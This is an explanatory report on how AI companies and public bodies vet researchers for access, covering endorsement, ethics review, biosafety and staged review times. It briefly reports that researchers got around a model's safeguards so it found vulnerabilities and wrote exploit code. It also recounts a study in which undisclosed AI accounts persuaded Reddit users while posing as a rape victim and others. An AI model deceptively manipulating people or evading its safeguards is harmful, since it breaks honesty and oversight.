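A law requiring audits would prevent a company from ending them after a bad report, but it would not fix the selection problem if the company could still hire whichever auditor it liked. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, has the same weakness. Its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

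Amodei's comparison with banks suggests a stronger remedy. Banks don't choose their supervisors, who work for the regulator. A regulator or another third party could likewise assign evaluators to AI companies. A company could object to a particular person over a security risk or a conflict of interest, but it couldn't reject an organisation for being too critical. Companies could also pay into a common fund instead of paying their evaluators directly, which would remove the financial pressure.

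Auditors also need standards to audit against, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence, so that researchers who were never invited can help develop the standards. Publishing more would conflict with the need for secrecy that Anthropic and OpenAI cite to justify redactions, and an auditor chosen by a regulator would face the same conflict.

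## Why must an institution vouch for the applicant, and who is left out?

Companies ask for an institution's backing mainly because it gives them someone besides the applicant to hold responsible. The backing can range from a university email address to a contract under which the university pays for damage. With the weaker forms, the institution may not know about the application. Public systems for sharing sensitive data have dealt with the same problem for longer, and they too leave out many capable people.

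### From an email address to a contract

The table runs from the weakest form of endorsement to the strongest.

| Form | What it proves | What it leaves unproved | Whom the company can hold responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational email address | The applicant can read mail at that domain | Their current role, and whether anyone there knows about the project | The account holder |
| Current affiliation | The applicant works or studies there now | Permission for this project | The applicant |
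| Employer's consent | Someone allowed the applicant to take part, if the consent is real | That anyone assessed the research or will supervise it | The applicant, if they only attest to it; possibly the employer, if it signs |
| Principal-investigator status | The applicant leads a group and decides who joins it | Authority to make promises for the institution | The investigator |
| Authorised signatory | The institution itself has agreed | That the signatory understands the research | The institution, for what it promised |
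| Contract with liability | The institution has accepted a financial risk | That it could pay for serious harm, or prevent it | The institution, in court if necessary |

An institutional email address is easy to check, so it suits programmes with thousands of applicants. But universities often let graduates, visitors and retired staff keep theirs. A staff directory or an employment contract is better evidence of a current position, though neither shows that the employer wants the project to happen.

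An employer's consent is less certain when the company has only the applicant's word for it. Applicants to AI for Science only promise Anthropic that they have their employer's permission, and a researcher who misunderstood the university's policy could mistakenly make that promise. Anthropic puts the credits in the account of the organisation named in the application, so an administrator might still notice them.

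The table is ordered by how much responsibility the institution takes on, not by how much the endorser knows about the applicant. A principal investigator may have worked with a student for three years and would notice if the student dropped the agreed project, while the university's authorised signatory has probably never met the student. A company that wants an endorser who knows the applicant and an institution that accepts liability therefore needs two people to sign. OpenAI's biology terms rely mostly on the signatory, since they put the legal promises on the institution.

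### What an institution adds

The best argument for requiring endorsement is that an institution can supervise and discipline researchers in ways an AI company can't. A lab head can ask to see someone's results, and colleagues may notice odd behaviour that would never appear in a log of requests. A university can also suspend a researcher, open a misconduct inquiry or withhold a degree. These penalties can end a career, so for most scientists they are a much bigger threat than having an AI company close their account.

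The institution also has a continuing reason to behave well, because if it vouches carelessly for one person, the company may stop trusting its other researchers. An individual who gets banned has less to lose and may try again under another name. If a researcher causes damage and disappears, the company can still reach the institution, which has a legal department and usually some insurance.

Requiring an institution to vouch for applicants also saves the company a lot of administrative work, because it can check a university once and let it manage hundreds of users instead of investigating each of them. The university already knows who has left and whose contract has ended.

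These advantages depend on the institution supervising the work. A chemistry department controls its storeroom, but it may not know what a postdoc types into a model at home. Lawsuits also come only after the harm. Endorsement is therefore better at deterring careless or opportunistic misuse than at stopping an insider who has good credentials and doesn't expect to be caught.

### The EU's vetted researchers

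The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share internal data with "vetted researchers". Researchers apply to a public authority, and the company can't turn them down just because it dislikes their project.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first chatbot to come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has to comply by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). Vetted researchers will then be able to request data about the service, which might include records of content moderation or tests of new features, but the rules don't give them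 a right to use a model with fewer safeguards.

Article 40 of the DSA sets the conditions, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) fills in the procedure. Applicants must show:

- affiliation with a research organisation
- independence from commercial interests
- who funds the project
- the ability to keep the data secure and confidential and to protect personal information
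- that they need the data, for the period requested, and are not asking for more than the research requires
- that the research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or assess measures against those risks
- a commitment to publish the results free of charge

According to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, the definition of a research organisation extends beyond universities and can include civil society organisations that do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. But under YouTube's *Program policies*, its own research programme admits only students, research staff and faculty at accredited institutions that grant degrees.

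The DSA requires applicants to demonstrate that they are independent of commercial interests, so disclosing an interest is not enough. The declaration covers interests relevant to the project. A researcher who has received free credits from OpenAI and wants data about ChatGPT should therefore explain the credits in the application. The Irish guide does not set a rule for past funding from a platform.

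The process then has six steps:

1. The lead researcher registers on an EU portal and submits one application for each service, naming everyone on the team.
2. The application goes to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the DSA. It can be the one in the institution's country or the one where the company has its EU base, but only the latter makes the decision.
3. That coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to send the company a formal request for the data or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date.
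4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would create significant risks to security or confidential information, including trade secrets.
5. If the company disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can propose mediation and pay for it. The coordinator may decline. Choosing a mediator can take 20 working days and the mediation another 40.
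6. The company gives the team access on the date and under the conditions that the coordinator has set.

Commercial considerations alone don't justify a refusal, but they can lead the coordinator to require a more secure method of access, such as a system that lets researchers analyse the data without downloading it.

Access covers one project and the people named in the application. A team that hires a new student must submit another application for that person, and nobody may show the data to a journal's reviewers. The coordinator can also withdraw access at any time, as Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes.

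### Early results under the DSA

In practice, the institution has to do much more than supply the documents the European Commission describes. The Commission suggests an employment contract as proof of affiliation and mentions a commitment letter from the research organisation as one way to show that safeguards exist.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejection in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of them had taken part in a pilot for the new procedure. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of the seven criteria.

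The applicants failed to prove their affiliation, even though they worked full time at the universities. Their documents were not in an official language of the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, whose *Vetted Researcher Data Access* limits assessment to material in English or Irish. The regulator also found their evidence on security, commercial independence, the choice of data and the publication plan insufficient.

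Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that Article 40 requires "an institutional application with a researcher's face". They advise involving the data protection officer, security staff, data managers and lawyers from the start. If a team spans several universities, the universities may also need contracts with each other that settle who pays if someone leaks the data. Few researchers can get help from all these people, and some of the jobs may not exist at small institutions.

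The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. No researcher had obtained access by then, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In a mid-September talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS said that coordinators had still approved no applications and were reviewing them closely, often over several rounds with the researchers.

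This is a poor result for a system almost a year old, but it doesn't show that the criteria are impossible to meet. The first applicants had little guidance, and much of the work falls on one regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025) lists Ireland as responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered. Researchers also have to request specific data without knowing what a platform collects, as the Weizenbaum Institute noted in its analysis of the rules. Companies must publish data catalogues to help with this, but Weller called the existing ones superficial.

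### Genetic data in the United States

NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, controls access to genetic data from study volunteers. Names are removed, but a genome can still identify someone, and a leak could reveal a family's disease risks. The arrangements described here are as of 2025.

The applicant must be a permanent employee at roughly the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist. Graduate students and postdocs can use the data under that person's supervision but can't apply themselves. The applicant describes the planned research and lists the colleagues at the same institution who will take part. Collaborators at other institutions submit their own requests.

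The application then goes to the institution's signing official, who has authority to make commitments to NIH on its behalf. By signing, the official commits the institution to the terms of use, including the security requirements. An NIH data access committee decides whether the project fits what the volunteers consented to. If the volunteers agreed only to cancer research, a study of intelligence would not qualify. Approval normally lasts a year, and the investigator reports on the work to renew it.

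This arrangement combines an investigator who knows the science and the team with a signing official who can bind the university, two kinds of endorser that company programmes often separate. NIH also checks the purpose, so it doesn't have to rely on the institution's judgement of it. But junior researchers can't get access without a senior sponsor, however good their proposal is.

### The UK's accredited researchers

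Britain puts more weight on the individual. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, accredited researchers can work with government data stripped of names and other direct identifiers. To become fully accredited, a person needs a degree with substantial quantitative content or equivalent research experience. They must also take a training course, pass a test and sign a declaration. Accreditation lasts five years. Less experienced researchers can get provisional accreditation and work under supervision.

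An accredited researcher still needs approval for each project. The organisations that run the secure data services use a framework called the Five Safes, which the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s:

- **Safe people:** can the researchers be trusted to follow the rules?
- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe settings:** does the place or system prevent unauthorised use?
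- **Safe data:** how much could the data reveal about a person?
- **Safe outputs:** could the published results identify anyone?

In a typical secure service, a researcher analyses the data on a controlled system and can't copy results out. Staff check each table or chart before releasing it. A researcher who unlawfully discloses personal information can be prosecuted and imprisoned for up to two years.

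No single part therefore has to be perfect. A researcher with bad intentions may pass the training course but still has to get the data past the output check. The law also punishes the researcher directly, so that sanction doesn't depend on an employer.

### What carries over to a general-purpose model

All three systems protect a known set of data for a stated purpose. The EU coordinator can specify which records a team gets and when access ends. A frontier model has no equivalent boundary. Someone approved to study vaccine stability can ask in the next message how to make a virus more transmissible, without having to unlock a separate file.

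A research plan is therefore weaker evidence of how someone will use a model than of how they will use a dataset. The company can still compare the researcher's requests with the plan. If a vaccine group starts asking about explosives, a monitor can flag the change without deciding whether explosives research is ever legitimate. Less obvious departures are harder to catch, because good research often changes direction.

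Some of the Five Safes apply to AI models better than others. "Safe settings" works quite well for a hosted model, because the company keeps control of access. "Safe data" roughly corresponds to limiting what the model will help with, for example by keeping the filters for the most dangerous requests in place after a researcher is approved.

"Safe outputs" is the difficult one. A statistician can wait a few days for someone to check a table, but a researcher who sends a model thousands of requests can't wait for a person to read every answer, so automatic filters have to do most of the checking. The filters also have to act before the researcher sees the answer, because someone who has read a dangerous laboratory method can write it down even if the system blocks downloads.

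Britain's accreditation of individual researchers looks more useful for AI than its approval of projects. A course on handling dangerous outputs, followed by a test and a legal declaration, would give independent researchers a credential to show AI companies. They could also keep it when they change jobs. But AI companies can't create criminal penalties, and without those, accreditation would deter misuse less than it does in Britain.

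The EU system tells applicants why they were rejected, which is how Goanta and Iamnitchi learned exactly what they had got wrong. Companies could do the same now, but Anthropic gives no individual explanations to people it turns down for its safety credits. Detailed explanations could help a fraudster improve a false application, but that is a weak reason for not telling an applicant that a document is missing.

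### Researchers without an institution

Independent researchers lose most when a company requires affiliation. Anthropic's safety credits and the defensive tiers of both cybersecurity programmes are open to them, but OpenAI's credits and biology programmes are not. The EU requires affiliation only for access to more sensitive data. Someone without a research organisation can't become a vetted researcher, but can apply to a platform for its publicly accessible data if they meet conditions on independence, funding and security.

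OpenAI expresses interest in researchers with few institutional resources. This fits its affiliation rule when the researcher is a lecturer at a poorly funded university, but conflicts with it when the researcher is a former academic who works alone and has even fewer institutional resources. OpenAI's application portal also encourages early-stage researchers to apply, many of whom are between positions or on short contracts. A postdoc whose contract ends after six months can lose the remaining credits, because they aren't transferable.

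If the rule is meant to prevent fraud, a record of published work or a reference from a recognised researcher could do that for people without an employer. OpenAI could limit the cost of any mistake by offering them a smaller first grant.

Students who belong to an institution can still lack a sponsor. Anthropic's free subscriptions for labs depend on a principal investigator, and NIH won't take applications from graduate students. A student whose supervisor works on something else may have the skills and the university affiliation but nobody willing to sponsor them. This gives supervisors influence over which questions students ask, including questions that might embarrass a company that funds the lab.

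Small nonprofits may be eligible but lack the staff to handle the application. OpenAI accepts them for credits if they do research, and the EU can count them as research organisations. But a four-person charity may have no lawyer to read an indemnity clause and no security officer to describe its safeguards. It could be turned down because its paperwork looks worse than a university's, even if it is excellent at testing models for bias.

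A larger organisation can host a researcher who has no institution to vouch for them. A university can offer a visiting position, or an established nonprofit can take on an independent project. This helps only if the host supervises the work, because a second signature from an organisation that endorses anyone for a fee would give the company very little assurance.

### Countries and nationalities

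Some researchers are ineligible because of where they live or what passport they hold, even though an institution is willing to vouch for them. The rules differ, so a researcher can qualify under one and fail another.

The country list for AI for Science is based on legal residence, so it excludes an American who is a legal resident of China. It doesn't exclude an Iranian citizen doing a postdoc in Toronto, although Anthropic separately bars anyone whom sanctions or export controls prohibit from taking part. OpenAI looks at where applicants for its credits are based. The EU's rules don't require vetted researchers to live in the EU, according to Weller, but those outside it may wait longer because sending data abroad can require extra checks.

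Since April 2025, NIH has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data. The rule depends on the institution's location, so a Chinese citizen at an American university can still work with the data under an approved investigator. This takes supervision into account, but it also excludes every researcher at a university in Tehran, including those with no connection to the government.

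The US export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, regardless of supervision. A British postdoc at an American university would have been barred even if the university had checked her background, supervised her work and accepted full liability.

Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that, according to Anthropic, the government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, and finding the same vulnerabilities doesn't prove that the models were equally capable in general. But if the comparison is right, the controls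 did little to keep that particular ability from foreign attackers, while foreign researchers lost a tool they were using openly. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over its international partners' access to Mythos 5.

Institutions could make a future nationality rule less disruptive, though not fairer. Many American universities already have export-control offices that check which foreign staff may work with restricted technology. A company could ask these offices to confirm who is eligible and keep the model available to those people, instead of suspending it for everyone as Anthropic did. Foreign researchers would still lose access, and their own universities would have to tell them.

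## Is ethics approval required, and what does it cover?

AI companies rarely ask for ethics approval when researchers apply for access, but a researcher who studies people may still need it under US law or university policy. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) gives this approval, and in many other countries a research ethics committee does. Both exist mainly to protect the people who take part in a study, so their approval is weak evidence that nobody will misuse the model or the results.

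### What the companies' rules say

The published rules for the OpenAI and Anthropic credit programmes don't mention IRB approval, and neither do the listed requirements for OpenAI's main biology programmes. *Request access*, OpenAI's form for the GPT-Rosalind research preview, doesn't mention a committee's approval either.

Ethics approval can be required even where it isn't mentioned. OpenAI's usage policies require credit recipients to comply with the law, so someone who skips a legally required review also breaks OpenAI's rules. In biology, applicants promise OpenAI that they have all the internal approvals they need, which presumably include IRB approval if their university requires it.

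OpenAI has become more explicit about ethics review when it funds research on vulnerable people. In December 2025 it offered mental health grants of $5,000 to $100,000, for topics that included grief and the experiences of people with mental illness. The published rules from OpenAI (2025) didn't mention ethics review. For its September 2026 grants on teenagers, OpenAI told applicants who planned to study minors to explain the "relevant institutional or independent ethics-review process" and how they would respond if a participant disclosed harm or imminent risk. The published list of materials for that application didn't include an approval letter.

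### When US law requires review

The main US regulation on research with human participants is the Common Rule, which many federal agencies share. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces the rule's wording in the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). As of July 2026, the regulation was still in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

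The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. API credits from a company are not federal support, so a privately funded project may fall outside it. A project with an NIH grant falls under the rule even if the researcher gets the AI model for free. Institutions can also choose to apply the rule to all their research on people, "regardless of the source of support", in the words of a 2025 HHS notice. A university researcher therefore has to check the university's policy as well as the law.

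Two definitions determine whether a project needs review:

- **Research** is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Journalism about specific people doesn't count.
- **A human subject** is a living person about whom the researcher collects information by interacting with them or changing their environment. Someone also counts if the researcher uses private information that could readily identify them.

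If a project meets both definitions, it takes one of three routes.

| Route | Which studies | Who reviews them | Can the reviewer reject the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Listed categories, such as many surveys and studies of public data | Often nobody under the federal rule; some categories need a limited IRB review | Not in an expedited review |
| Expedited | Minimal-risk studies on a federal list, and minor changes to approved studies | The IRB's chair or one or more experienced members | No, only the full board can |
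| Full board | Other studies that need review | A meeting attended by most of the members, including a non-scientist | Yes, with written reasons |

"Minimal risk" means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. Many universities want their IRB office to confirm that a study is exempt, so researchers may not be able to decide this themselves.

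Four common types of AI research show how the rules work in practice.

**A benchmark with no human participants** usually needs no IRB review, even if it tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The researcher sends questions to the model and scores the answers, so there is no living person to study. If the researcher also gives the questions to human experts for comparison, the experts become subjects. That part may qualify as exempt, for example if the researcher records the scores without names.

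**A persuasion experiment** involves human subjects because the researcher tries to change what they think. It can be exempt if adults agree in advance to take part and the intervention is brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. HHS's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) describes this exemption as meant for studies where IRB review would add little protection, since the risk is low and participants have already agreed.

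This exemption doesn't cover a study that hides the AI from people who never agreed to an experiment, so the IRB would have to waive informed consent. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists three conditions for a waiver: the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research isn't practicable without the waiver.

Whether **an analysis of real users' chats** needs ethics approval depends on whether the researcher can identify the users. People often tell a chatbot things they don't expect anyone to publish, so the text can count as private information. The study may be exempt if the chats are already public, or if the researcher records the data without identifiers, doesn't contact the users and doesn't try to identify them. Removing account names may not be enough to prevent identification, because users sometimes mention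 their employer, illness and home town in the same conversation.

Data providers differ in whether they ask for ethics approval. OpenAI's form for economists who want its usage data has questions about privacy but doesn't mention an IRB. SOMAR, a social media data archive, can require documents from an IRB or ethics committee for some datasets. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that a 2021 study found that only 13.9% of the Reddit-based papers it examined mentioned an IRB or a similar term. Some of the other papers may have been exempt, so the figure doesn't show that the researchers broke any rules.

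**A trial of AI help with laboratory tasks** would probably need expedited or full-board review. The participants are human subjects, since the researcher gives some of them an AI model and measures how well everyone does. The study is hard to describe as harmless if they handle chemicals or microbes, and more likely to be exempt if they only plan an experiment on paper. The IRB would look at consent, privacy and the participants' safety, and a biosafety committee might have to review the laboratory work.

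### Why IRB approval says little about misuse

An IRB has to decide whether the risks to participants are reasonable compared with the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This makes it harder for a board to block a study over what politicians might do with the findings.

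AI companies worry about the long-range effects of research. Suppose a trial finds that a particular way of prompting a model helps novices grow a virus. The IRB can check that the novices gave consent and worked safely, but under the regulation, it should not consider what a terrorist could do with the published method.

HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, from a federal advisory committee, notes that IRBs commonly consider risks to non-participants and their communities. For example, a board might ask about the privacy of a relative whom a user mentions in a chat. But these are mostly risks from carrying out the study, and a board can take them seriously without judging how strangers might use the results.

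Like a biosafety committee's letter, IRB approval also can't show that the researcher's prompts will stay within the approved project.

### Biosafety committees and dual-use policy

Biosafety committees deal with dangerous material, so their work is closer to the misuse problem. The University of Alabama's *Project Registration* requires biosafety committee approval before any work with biological material or recombinant DNA begins. At the University of North Texas Health, the committee aims to keep the workplace safe, prevent environmental contamination and comply with the law. A committee with these goals can prevent accidents effectively without asking whether a scientist has bad intentions.

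Dual-use research policy adds a check for misuse. The US policy that took effect in May 2025 required institutions to identify two categories of federally funded research. Category 1 covered certain experiments with dangerous agents and toxins, and Category 2 covered work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential.

*Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* describes how the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, applied the policy as of November 2025. The biosafety committee screened every protocol it received and referred possible cases to the Institutional Review Entity, which worked with the researcher to assess the risks and benefits and draft a plan to reduce the risks. The researcher then sent progress reports to the federal funder.

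In May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The order also called for a replacement policy, and federal policy now prohibits some high-risk research.

Universities have had to rewrite their procedures to reflect new rules on dual-use and gain-of-function research. The University of North Texas Health, for example, updated its committee's charter in August 2025. An applicant with an older approval letter should ask the biosafety office whether the letter is still valid.

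Even an up-to-date dual-use review can miss computational work. Someone who uses a model on a laptop to redesign a toxin may not handle any of the materials that require a biosafety protocol at the Maryland university.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University created a separate review for the social risks that IRBs leave out (Bernstein et al., 2021, *Ethics and Society Review*). Researchers applying to a Stanford AI grant programme had to write a statement about how their project could harm society and how they would reduce the risk. A panel of faculty from different disciplines read each statement and could ask for changes. Researchers received the money only after completing the process.

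The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. The issues it raised most often included harm to minority groups, dual use and unrepresentative datasets. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% felt that the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the researchers were judging the effect on their own work. The evaluation didn't measure whether the changes prevented any harm. A similar statement could help AI companies get honest applicants to think about how others might use their results, but a dishonest applicant could write a good one too.

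### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A university ethics committee approved a Zurich persuasion experiment, but the experiment still broke the rules of the community it studied. The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, wanted to know how persuasive AI is when people don't know they are in an experiment (*Can AI Change Your View*, 2025).

The study took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-powered accounts to comment on 1,061 posts. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

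The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas wrote the reply.

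The models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The accounts waited at least ten minutes before replying and didn't disclose that an AI had written the comments.

The researchers excluded posts that users had deleted, leaving 478. Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary human comments. But these results leave out more than half of the posts, and the researchers didn't randomly assign any posts to human commenters. Profiling people without their knowledge to personalise the comments made no clear difference compared with using generic ones.

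The ethics committee saw problems with the Reddit study in advance. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with Reddit's rules. Swissinfo reports that the committee received the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies, and that only this one used AI bots. According to Ho (2025), a university spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the wider project was about reducing polarisation in political discussions.

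The researchers told the Reddit forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and they admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Some of their accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

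The moderators revealed the experiment to the forum in late April 2025 and complained to the university. The lead researcher received a formal warning, but the university initially defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, argued in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants are providing a service and must know about even small risks.

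Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. The university told 404 Media that the committee's advice was "not legally binding" and that the researchers would not publish their results (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee planned stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

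This team would have looked good in an application for API credits because it had a university affiliation, a pre-registered design and an ethics committee's approval. In their summary, the researchers mention the approval but none of the committee's reservations. A company that wants to rely on ethics approval should therefore ask for the committee's letter, including any conditions or recommendations, and ask how the researcher has dealt with them.

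### What ethics review still adds

Ethics review is still useful to a company because it provides a second reader and a written record. An IRB must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and members can't review a project in which they have a conflict of interest. A researcher who would never intentionally misuse a model may still miss an obvious risk to participants that another reader can catch.

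The ethics review record makes it harder for researchers to change their account of a study later. They have to report proposed changes to the IRB promptly and normally can't make them until it approves. A company can compare the approved protocol with the access application and ask about any differences. In the Zurich case, the committee's earlier advice also showed that the researchers had known about the problems before they started.

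How much an ethics review adds depends on the type of review, since a full-board study has had several reviewers and an exempt one may have had none. Companies could reasonably ask for ethics documents when a project involves human participants, but asking everyone for them would mostly create extra work for people who run benchmarks.

### Review times and researchers without an institution

The Common Rule doesn't set a deadline for IRB decisions. Green and colleagues (2006) measured how long it took to get one observational study approved at 43 US veterans' clinics, and the median was about nine months. Thirty-one boards required full review, ten used expedited review, one exempted the study and one rejected it.

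A survey at one university should be much faster than that. The study is also old, and most federally supported studies that span several US sites now use a single IRB. But boards differ enough that researchers have good reason to ask the local IRB how long recent projects took on each route. Biosafety review can add time. The University of Alabama estimates four to six weeks if the committee doesn't ask for revisions. The AI company also does its own review, so researchers should start the ethics application early.

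Independent researchers have no university IRB, and without federal support the Common Rule may not apply to them. They may still need approval for a journal or a funder, and participants deserve the same protection whoever runs the study. They have two main options:

- **Pay an independent IRB.** These boards review studies for a fee. OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers explicitly allow for an "independent" review process.
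- **Work with someone at a university.** The university's IRB may be able to cover the outside researcher, but both sides should first agree in writing on who is responsible for what. Harvard University, for example, has procedures for research with outside collaborators and for reviewing studies on behalf of other institutions.

If a project has no participants and uses no private data, a company may need only a short explanation of why the project doesn't involve human subjects. Researchers who plan to recruit people should arrange IRB review beforehand, because a review after the study ends can't protect the participants.

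## How does staged review work, and how long does it take?

Companies review applications in stages, from a basic eligibility check to monitoring after approval. Published waits range from two days for Anthropic's lowest cybersecurity tier to more than four months for OpenAI credits, depending on when the researcher applies. OpenAI gives no target review time for its cybersecurity or biology programmes. Neither company publishes an approval rate or a median decision time for any of the programmes below. Procedures are as of early December 2026 unless another date is given.

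### The stages of review

The order varies between programmes, and the credit programmes skip several stages.

| Stage | What goes in | Who or what decides | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Country, type of applicant, plan and account settings | Often software | Wrong account or plan, or an unsupported region |
| Identity | Photo ID and possibly a selfie, or business registration details | Persona runs the check; the company decides what follows | Expired ID, blurry photo or incorrect registration number |
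| Expertise | Certificates, accreditations or past work | The company | Reviewers can't confirm the evidence, or the names don't match |
| Purpose and risk | A description of the project or security work | The company, with the US government for Anthropic's Specialized Access | The work is outside the programme's scope or too risky |
| Terms | Acceptance by someone with authority | The applicant or institution | Nobody with authority will sign, or forms come back late |
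| Activation | The administrator's settings | The administrator, then software | The settings don't meet the requirements |
| Monitoring | Records of how people use the model | Automated flags, which people at Anthropic can review | The activity breaks the rules |
| Renewal or withdrawal | A new application, or a change in the user's circumstances or the rules | The company, sometimes a government | The user no longer qualifies |

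Software can stop an application before anyone reads it. OpenAI says individuals who want Daybreak Blue can't start the identity check until they have an eligible plan and the right security settings. In an organisation, any user can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it.

Passing Persona's check doesn't guarantee approval at OpenAI, which makes its own decision afterwards. The process can also stall if Persona's email goes to the wrong person, so applicants should name a contact who will look out for it.

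The companies reveal less about who judges expertise, purpose and risk. For GPT-Rosalind, a member of OpenAI's team reviews the submission and follows up. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a person reads every application for Defense Access. In an October version of its cybersecurity rules, Anthropic did list factors that could lead it to refuse an organisation:

- The organisation's main business is outside the programme's defensive purpose.
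- Anthropic can't confirm who the organisation is or what it does.
- Someone could divert the capabilities, or the organisation could be forced to hand over access.
- The organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which makes Anthropic more cautious.
- The organisation doesn't meet the requirements of the tier.

An excellent security team could therefore fail because of its customers or its country's laws, and another certificate wouldn't help.

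After an administrator turns on Daybreak at OpenAI, the change usually takes about 10 minutes to reach a ChatGPT workspace and up to about 15 minutes to reach an API project. OpenAI suggests testing access by asking the model for a working exploit for a known React flaw and running it only on a local machine. A refusal doesn't prove that the approval is missing, because it may come from a wrong setting, an old API key or a safeguard that still applies to approved users.

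Access can take longer for Anthropic customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. Their access to Mythos models starts about five business days after approval. Those with a committed contract must also fill in a short form and accept an offer in the provider's marketplace.

### Getting a lower tier first

An organisation can start some of its work before the full review ends, because Anthropic first grants it any lower tier for which it already qualifies. Suppose a bank's red team applies for Red Team Access on a Monday. If Anthropic decides on the lower tier as quickly as it aims to for ordinary Defense Access applications, the team could be analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities by Wednesday. It couldn't use the programme to develop exploits until Anthropic approved Red Team Access, and the target for that decision is two weeks.

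An organisation keeps its Defense Access while applying for a higher tier. A company on Claude's Team plan is limited to Defense Access, so it would first need an Enterprise or API account to get a higher tier.

OpenAI decides on Daybreak Blue and Red separately, and it doesn't promise Blue to organisations waiting for a decision on Red. But it recommends that most security teams start with Blue, and applying for Blue first has much the same effect as being given it while waiting for Red.

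Some approvals have to happen one after another. A testing firm that wants to serve clients needs an Anthropic tier before it can apply to run a managed service, and that second review takes about a week. Even if Anthropic met its targets for both reviews, the firm would wait about three weeks for Red Team Access and permission to use it for clients.

### Published decision times

| Programme | When the company decides | What can add to the wait |
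|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | March, June, September and December | Up to six weeks for the credits to arrive |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | First Monday of each month | None stated |
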